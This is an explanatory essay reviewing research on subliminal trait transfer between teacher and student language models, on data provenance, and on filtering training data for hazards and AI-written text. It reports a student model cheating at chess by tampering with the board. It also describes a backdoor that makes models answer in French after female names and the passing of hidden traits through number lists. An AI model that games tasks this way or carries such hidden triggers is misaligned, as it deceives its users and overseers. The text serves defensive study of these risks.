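A fondness for owls is a harmless trait that a one-line prompt can produce. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested more complex traits in recent Qwen models, using the same base model for teacher and student.

| Trait | Teacher | Student | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a random network (R²) | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.27 for a linear formula |
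| Counting letters | 95.2% | 59.8% | 27.3% for the original model |
| Answering in French after a female name | 95.5% | 23.5% | 0.0% after a male name |
| Cheating at chess | Nearly always | 58.3% | 10.9% for the original model |

The first task required a skill that the original model didn't have. The team made a small neural network with 420 random parameters and trained the teacher on 50,000 examples to predict the network's four outputs from its four inputs. The student trained on lists of words and answers to everyday requests, with all digits and task-related words filtered out. Its predictions explained 38% of the variation in the outputs (R² = 0.38). This was far below the teacher's score but above that of the best linear formula, so the student had learned some of the network's nonlinear behaviour. The effect was weaker with two other random networks.

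This student learned more than a single steering vector could reproduce. A steering vector is a constant shift in a model's internal activity, and one theory holds that students learn one that imitates the teacher's system prompt. A vector that the team optimised directly for the task did as well as the student on ordinary inputs, with an R² of 0.39. On inputs halfway between whole numbers, the vector's R² fell to 0.11 and the student's to 0.29. The theory may still explain simple preferences.

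In the backdoor experiment, a female name triggered the hidden behaviour, a switch to French. The three students were trained only on numbers, yet they showed this behaviour at rates from 15.0% to 38.8%. The backdoor also worked with female names that the teacher hadn't trained on. The team kept only the half of the number sequences that were most characteristic of the teacher. This selection suits a test of what is possible, but it probably made the transfer stronger.

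The chess task pits a model against an engine it can beat only by tampering with the game, for example by overwriting the board. Three students trained only on number sequences from a cheating teacher, and each played 64 games. They tried to cheat in 58.3% of the games and won 43.2%. Students of teachers with no tendency to cheat tried to in at most 7.3% of theirs, so training on number sequences doesn't cause cheating by itself. This is the most worrying of the four results, because it involves an agent taking real actions and its training data contains no evidence of the trait.

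#### Why token probabilities help

For three of these four results, the student trained on the teacher's token probabilities instead of its written output. Letter counting was the exception. Training on written output uses only the token the teacher happened to pick. Training on probabilities uses the loss

L = −Σ p_T(v) log p_S(v)

where p_T(v) and p_S(v) are the probabilities that the teacher and student give to token v. The experiments used only the teacher's 32 likeliest tokens at each position, minus any that the filter would remove.

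The teacher's probabilities contain much more information about small changes than the numbers sampled from them do. If a trait raises the probability of writing a particular number from 1% to 1.2%, the difference is visible directly in the probabilities, but it takes about 10,000 sampled numbers to reach two standard errors.

With written output alone, the student learned to answer in the right format but didn't learn to predict the random network. The backdoor still passed to the student, but this took 4.5 million sequences, 50 times as many, and the rate of French answers peaked at 17.0%. A developer who buys written answers from another company is therefore less exposed than one who distils its own model's probabilities.

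In every case, the student fell short of its teacher. Dubiński and colleagues also got stronger transfer by applying LoRA only to the model's attention layers, which is not standard practice. They call their results an existence proof and don't know how common such transfer is in commercial training, where datasets are larger and more varied. In their letter-counting test, a student from another model family scored 9.5%, about the same as its control.

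### What to record about generated data

Inspecting the content of generated data, including rewritten web pages, can't show that it is safe to train on. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026), a teacher model with a favourite animal paraphrased text accurately. Training on the paraphrases raised student models' preference for that animal by up to 19 percentage points, even when the text expressed dislike of it. If a misaligned model rewrote the pharmacist's page about bleach and ammonia, a reviewer could confirm every fact and still miss a trait that might pass to the student.

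*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that shuffling or paraphrasing an existing dataset destroys the signal. This may be compatible with Gisler and colleagues' findings, because their paraphrases came from the biased teacher. A developer could use a model with a different base to rewrite a teacher's output, though this would add the second model's own errors and tendencies.

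Avoiding lists of numbers wouldn't solve the problem either. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found the effect in eight new fine-tuning tasks. In a text summarisation task, a preference for whales passed to students almost every time, but a preference for giraffes didn't pass at all. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports transfer of animal and facial preferences in models that process images, again with large differences between traits and models.

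A provenance record for generated data should therefore identify the base model, any fine-tuning, the system prompt and the exact version of the weights. In the owl experiment, the teacher and its control were the same model with different system prompts, so a record that named only the model would be identical for both datasets. The most common entry for synthetic datasets in the Data Provenance Initiative's audit, "ChatGPT, version unspecified", includes none of these four details.

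The record should also show whether the data includes token probabilities. Feng and colleagues add that an audit should consider how the developer will use the data, because the same dataset can have almost no effect with one training method and a strong effect with another.

This information matters most when the teacher and student share a base model. On current evidence, Olmo 3's developers took a fairly small risk of passing on traits when they used answers from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, because Olmo has a different base. The risk is larger when a company fine-tunes a new assistant on its previous assistant's output and both start from the same base. Two companies can also create this situation without knowing it if both fine-tune the same open-weight model and one later trains on the other's published data. Methods for identifying a model's teacher could help where records are missing,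 but only if the actual teacher is among the candidates tested.

The provenance record also has to go back further than the immediate teacher. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) passed a preference for owls through ten generations of models. Each student was a fresh copy of the same base model, trained only on numbers generated by the student before it. The first teacher mentioned owls in every test answer, the first student in 55.6% and the tenth in 21.1%. The base model never mentioned them in 300 answers. These rates may not be typical, because the team chose two of its three starting teachers for their high rate of usable output.

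A developer who knows the teacher can test it, but a simple behavioural test can miss the trait. When Vo and colleagues removed the default system prompt, the tenth-generation students never mentioned owls, yet their internal activity was still shifted in the teachers' direction on every prompt. The student's trait can also differ from the teacher's. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) found that in 75.3% of cases, the probability of some other trait rose proportionally more than that of the teacher's own trait. For example, a teacher that favoured emerald could raise a student's preference for green more than its preference for emerald.

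Developers therefore need to test for related traits with the prompts they used in training, and ideally also examine the model's internal activity. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* proposes a method for detecting such transfer and reports that the method prevents it without harming task performance, but the traits studied were animal preferences.

Even a complete record can't show that a teacher model had no harmful traits, because its developer may not have found them yet. But if someone finds one later, the record makes it possible to list every model trained on that teacher's output, directly or through other models.

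## Whether filtering can keep pace with larger datasets

For most pages in a web crawl, the provenance record is little more than an address and a date, so developers have to judge the text itself. They do this with filters, and the datasets they filter keep growing. The claim that filtering can keep pace rests on four premises:

1. Filtering stays cheap compared with training.
2. The number of mistakes stays tolerable, counted in documents and not only in percentages.
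3. A person or a model can recognise the hazard in the text.
4. Developers can afford to lose the data they discard.

All four conditions have to hold for the same hazard. They often conflict, because a more accurate filter usually costs more to run and a stricter one removes more useful data.

### Cost

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, while just reading a token takes about two. If a filter with n parameters reads a pool of P tokens, and the developer then trains a model with N parameters on D tokens, the cost of filtering as a share of training is

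nP / (3ND)

ModernBERT-Large, the classifier in *Deep Ignorance*, has 395 million parameters. Running it on all 8.1 trillion tokens of Olmo 3's cleaned web pool would add about 0.6% to the compute used to pretrain the 32-billion-parameter model. *Deep Ignorance* estimated a similar share, 0.83%, for its own filter. The share stays the same if the pool and the number of training tokens grow in proportion, and it falls if the trained model grows and the classifier doesn't.

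Small classifiers can also perform well. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, a purpose-built classifier with 224 million parameters identified medical tokens with an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 0.894, compared with 0.812 for ModernBERT-Large.

The cost is much higher if only a large model can judge the text. A grader as big as Olmo 3 itself would add about half the cost of pretraining. Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues (2026), in *TBDFILTERING*, reduce this cost by grading a sample:

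1. An embedding model turns each chunk of text into 768 numbers, so that chunks with similar content lie close together. An algorithm then groups the chunks into clusters, and the clusters into larger clusters.
2. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, grades up to 100 random chunks from a cluster on a scale from 0 to 5.
3. If the average grade is high, the developer keeps the whole cluster, and if it is low, the developer discards it. Otherwise the method moves on to the smaller clusters inside and repeats the grading.

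Gemini graded fewer than 10% of the chunks, although the embedding model still had to process them all. The team trained models with 270 million to 4 billion parameters on 172 billion tokens chosen this way. These models' average benchmark scores were 1% to 5% higher, in relative terms, than those of models trained on unfiltered data.

That experiment filtered for quality, and the method would be much less reliable for rare hazards. Suppose a cluster of 10,000 chunks about chemistry contains ten hazardous ones. A sample of 100 would miss all ten about 90% of the time, and even if it included one, a single bad grade would barely change the average. The method's guarantee assumes that the tree contains clusters that are nearly all good or nearly all bad. A collection of laboratory protocols might form such a cluster, but poisoned comments scattered across ordinary pages wouldn't.

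### Errors in absolute numbers

Suppose a developer has 15 billion documents, of which 0.01%, or 1.5 million, are hazardous. A filter with 99% recall and a 1% false positive rate would miss 15,000 hazardous documents and remove about 150 million harmless ones. Only about 1% of the documents it removed would be hazardous.

A second, slower filter can check the documents that the first one flags. In the table, the second filter is also assumed to have 99% recall and a 1% false positive rate, with mistakes unrelated to the first filter's. In the last column, the developer sets the first filter to flag more documents, which raises its recall to 99.9% and its false positive rate to 5%.

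| | First filter alone | With a second filter | Looser first filter, with a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents the second filter reads | None | 151 million | 751 million |
| Hazardous documents missed | 15,000 | 29,850 | 16,485 |
| Good documents removed | 150 million | 1.5 million | 7.5 million |
| Hazardous share of removed documents | 1% | 50% | 17% |

The second filter saves nearly all the good documents, but it can't find hazardous ones that the first filter let through, and it wrongly clears some that the first filter caught. The looser version nearly solves that problem but requires five times as much reading.

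A developer who cared more about recall could run both filters on everything and remove whatever either one flagged. This would miss only 150 hazardous documents but remove about 300 million good ones, or 2% of the dataset. The figure of 150 depends heavily on the filters missing different documents, which they may not do.

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, tested the assumption that different filters make unrelated errors, using two detectors of AI-written text that work in very different ways. On 1.77 million English pages from before 2022, the detectors shared 5,278 false positives, close to the 5,422 expected by chance. But their misses were correlated (0.27 on one benchmark). Each detector missed about 28% of the AI-written text there, so both would miss about 8% if their misses were unrelated, whereas the correlation implies about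 13%. If safety filters behave similarly, a second filter is more reliable for keeping good documents than for catching hazardous ones.

A second filter can also do worse on real web pages than in tests, as Anthropic found with its two-stage filter for weapons information.

#### How many misses are too many?

With the same filter and the same share of hazardous documents, a dataset ten times larger would contain 150,000 missed documents instead of 15,000. This increase may not matter if harm depends on the hazardous share of the data, as it mostly did for unsafe pictures in *No Safe Dose*. If harm depends on the absolute number, recall has to improve as datasets grow. One simple backdoor needed only 250 documents. To miss fewer than that, the filter would need about 99.983% recall in the original example and about 99.998% in the larger one.

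Verifying such a figure would be difficult too. To be 95% confident of 99.983% recall, a developer would have to run about 18,000 known hazardous documents through the filter without a single miss. Those documents would also have to resemble the hazardous ones on the web, including those nobody has found yet.

Rathi and Radford warn that much larger models could learn from the few examples a filter misses. This warning is hard to assess for ordinary facts about a dangerous subject, because nobody knows whether the number of missed examples or their share of the training data matters more.

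### Recognising AI-written text

AI-written text is useful for testing how well filters recognize a type of content, because developers can count false alarms on the enormous number of web pages written before chatbots. There is no comparable period when pathogen research was absent from the web, so developers who want to filter it out can't measure false alarms this way.

Visokay and colleagues ran detectors on 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots, taken between 2019 and August 2026. Their main detector was an openly available version of the commercial product Pangram. They set its threshold to give a 1% false positive rate on test data. On real pages from before 2022, the rate was 4.5% for English and 28.5% for pages in English and another language. The false positives clustered within websites, which suggests that something about page templates triggers the detector.

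The detector caught 72% of the AI-written text on an English benchmark and only 36.3% on a multilingual one. The true rates on today's web are uncertain because much of the test text came from models of around 2023, and more than half of the non-English pages were in languages the test data didn't cover.

After correcting for these errors, the team estimates that 24% of all pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. For English-only pages, the estimate is 32.8%. Pew Research Center's survey of English pages from the previous month found 10%, but it counted only the pages its detector flagged. Allowing for a 28% miss rate would raise Pew's figure to only about 14%, so most of the gap probably comes from different thresholds and rules about which pages to include. A new crawl may contain much more AI-written text than the Pew figure suggests. The threefold difference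 between two careful studies a month apart also suggests that AI-written text is hard to recognize reliably.

If a developer used the open detector to filter English pages, and its measured rates held, the share of pages with AI-written text would fall from 33% to about 12%. The developer would lose 4.5% of the human-written pages, and about 89% of the removed pages would contain AI-written text. This precision is far higher than in the worked example because AI-written text is so common.

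The commercial Pangram 4 is much more accurate. It flagged only 2 of 20,100 pages from before 2022 and caught 70.8% of the multilingual benchmark. The figures for its overlap with the open version imply that it caught about 87% of the English benchmark. But the company charges by the word, and the team could afford to run it only on a small sample, so cost is part of the obstacle to filtering AI-written text.

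Edited text is harder to classify than fully generated text. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on essays submitted before ChatGPT's release. Both detectors rarely labelled these essays "AI". Pangram's false positive rate was much higher when the label "mixed" was counted as well. GPTZero's rate rose only slightly with that change, but about tenfold when less confident labels were counted too. A developer who wants to exclude lightly edited pages would probably lose more human writing.

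#### Scoring a whole corpus

A developer could instead estimate how contaminated a whole batch of documents is, so that errors on single documents average out. Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, measure three properties of a batch: the variety of its vocabulary, how quickly rare phrases tail off, and how much three small language models disagree about how predictable the text is. If f is the list of these measurements, and μ and Σ are their average and covariance in text known to be human, the score is

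s = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

A high score means that the batch is unusual compared with human text, after allowing for the fact that the three properties vary together.

In a very small test, the team compared 12 generated documents with 12 human ones for each of four small generators. The probability that a generated document scored higher than a human one was between 0.82 and 0.96, compared with 0.5 for guessing. None of the generated text came from a leading model, and the team has yet to compare the score with existing detectors.

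The more useful finding is that the method's false-positive rate depended on which documents were used to set its threshold. The method wrongly flagged 21% of clean encyclopedic, legal and clinical samples, against a target of 5%, when the threshold was set from the same 15 documents that defined "normal". When the threshold was set from a separate pool of 100 documents, the rate was between 4% and 7% for every type of text. Most of these samples were built from templates, so the rate could be higher for real legal or clinical documents.

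Removing too much data also did damage. The team hid eight invented facts in a batch that was 70% contaminated, removed the highest-scoring parts first and fine-tuned a small model on the rest. The model recalled the facts as well as before when up to 60% of the batch was removed. At 75%, the filter had started to delete the facts, and recall fell from 100% to 75% in one version and from 87.5% to 62.5% in the other. A developer filtering a real crawl doesn't know how much of it is contaminated and so can't tell where to stop.

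### When models label the data

Filters for dangerous subjects usually learn from examples that a larger model has labelled, so mistakes in the labels become mistakes in the filter. Rathi and Radford measured the effect by flipping some of their classifier's labels at random. The classifier already disagreed with the original labels 11% of the time. If a is its accuracy and r is the share of labels flipped, the new error rate is

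1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a)

so flipping 5% raises it from 11% to about 15%. Small increases like this made filtering much less effective, while further increases mattered less and less.

A developer can compensate for a poor classifier by lowering its threshold until it catches nearly everything it is meant to catch. This also removes a lot of good text, but a large enough model can learn the subjects the developer wants from what is left. Lowering the threshold worked in the experiments, although the more aggressive filters made the models worse at everything.

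The labels in those experiments came from models far more capable than the ones being trained. A company training the world's most capable model has no stronger model to do the labelling. The lack of one matters little for subjects that existing models already handle well, such as medicine, but it matters more if the new model could learn something dangerous from text that the labeller classes as harmless.

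Some evidence suggests that a weak labeller can be enough to train a more accurate classifier. Rathi and Radford used a 13-million-parameter classifier to label text, then trained a 224-million-parameter one on those labels. The larger classifier was more accurate than the smaller one at classifying individual tokens, but less accurate at classifying whole documents.

Better labelling can't help if the text contains no visible sign of the hazard. Even a careful reader would find nothing wrong with number lists that pass on a teacher model's misalignment, or with poisoned data written as ordinary prose. Even for dangerous knowledge, labels only mark text about a subject, while the developer wants to know which text improves a model's ability in it. Some text might do that without mentioning the subject.

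### Can developers afford to discard data?

Strict filtering leaves a small dataset, which the developer then has to repeat during training. Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) studied this trade-off in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* using CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions. They compared a full set of 128 million image-caption pairs with the 10% whose captions best fitted the images.

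When training covered 128 million examples, counting repeats, the filtered set gave an average accuracy 7.5 percentage points higher across 18 tasks. Beyond about 450 million examples, the unfiltered set was better. By then, the model had seen each filtered pair more than 30 times. The team models this with a number b that measures how useful a pair is for reducing error. After k repeats, it is

b × (1/2)^(k/τ)

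where τ is the number of repeats that halves it. Good pairs start with a higher usefulness than poor ones, but enough repetition makes a fresh poor pair more valuable. The best filter therefore depends on how long the developer plans to train. The exact crossover doesn't carry over to language models, which rarely repeat their data more than a few times.

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, reached a more radical conclusion for language models. They applied five standard filters to a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, and the filters kept between 2.1% and 50.4% of it. They then trained models of several sizes on the unfiltered sample and on each filtered version, for as long as more training kept helping, within their budget. At the smallest size, 15 million parameters, most of the filtered versions still produced better models than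 the unfiltered sample. At 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered sample eventually produced better models than any of the filtered versions.

They also added documents with their words shuffled into random order. These documents hurt small models, but a 330-million-parameter model did better with them than without, even when the shuffled text was several times as large as the original sample. The likely reason is that a shuffled sentence about the capital of France still puts "France" and "Paris" close together.

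This doesn't mean developers should stop filtering now. With a billion-parameter model, unfiltered data gave better results than filtered data after one pass through the 670-million-token sample, but only after about ten passes through a sample of 10 billion tokens. Mohri and colleagues estimate that for the full pool of 240 trillion tokens, training without filters would give better results at around 10^30 operations. That is about 2,000 times their figure for the largest current training runs and ten times a forecast they cite for 2030. Their estimate is a huge extrapolation, since the full pool is 24,000 times larger than their biggest sample.

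#### Why this doesn't settle the case for safety filters

These experiments measured how well models predict text and answer benchmark questions. Safety filters are supposed to make a model worse at predicting certain text, such as papers on pathogens. If a model trained without filters predicts those papers more accurately, that counts as a success in these experiments, even though it is a failure for safety.

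Mohri and colleagues' own theory makes the difference clear. Suppose that a share p of the training text relevant to a question supports the right answer. If a filter keeps a share t of that text and a share f of the text that supports wrong answers, the model's error falls by

−log(p + (1 − p) f/t)

The filter helps only if f is smaller than t. If p is 0.9 and f is half of t, the share of relevant text with the right answer rises from 90% to about 95%. In a small check of four exam subjects, Mohri and colleagues found at least ten times as many web documents supporting the right answers as contradicting them, so there was little to gain from filtering. A filter for dangerous knowledge is meant to lower t for questions about its subject. The formula correctly shows a loss of accuracy on those questions, which is what the developer wanted.

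False text is different because removing it improves both quality and safety. Mohri and colleagues expect that a model of any size would learn the wrong capital of France if it were trained on enough pages that gave the wrong answer. The same should be true of pages claiming that bleach and ammonia are safe to mix.

A large model that can learn from a document with its sentences shuffled may also learn from the fragments of a dangerous paper that a safety filter leaves behind, which would make filtering less effective.

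#### Where the two kinds of filter compete

Safety filters usually remove far less data than quality filters do. The strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed 8.4% of pretraining documents, so a developer could make up the loss by repeating about 9% of the remaining data. Making up for a quality filter that removes 98% of the tokens would take far more repetition.

However, the loss is uneven because a filter's false positives tend to be documents that resemble the hazard, such as technical papers in biology or the pharmacist's page about cleaning products. Quality filters rate much of this text highly, and developers often repeat it because it is scarce. Removing 1% of a dataset could therefore remove a large part of what a model would learn from it about laboratory safety. Filtering individual tokens would reduce this loss.

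Dropping the quality filter would also make safety filtering harder. Mohri and colleagues tested a reproduction of the filter used for the RefinedWeb dataset, and it kept 13% of the tokens. Without it, a safety filter would have to process nearly eight times as much text, which would raise screening costs. If the hazardous share stayed the same, the safety filter would also miss nearly eight times as many hazardous documents. The benefit of using all the text would be to the model's general ability.

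Mohri and colleagues used pages from before 2023, which contained very little AI-written text, and they say it's unclear whether the growing amount of it in newer crawls will be harmful. Unlike shuffled words, AI-written text reads like good writing, so a model is less likely to learn to separate it from other data, and its factual errors look much like facts.
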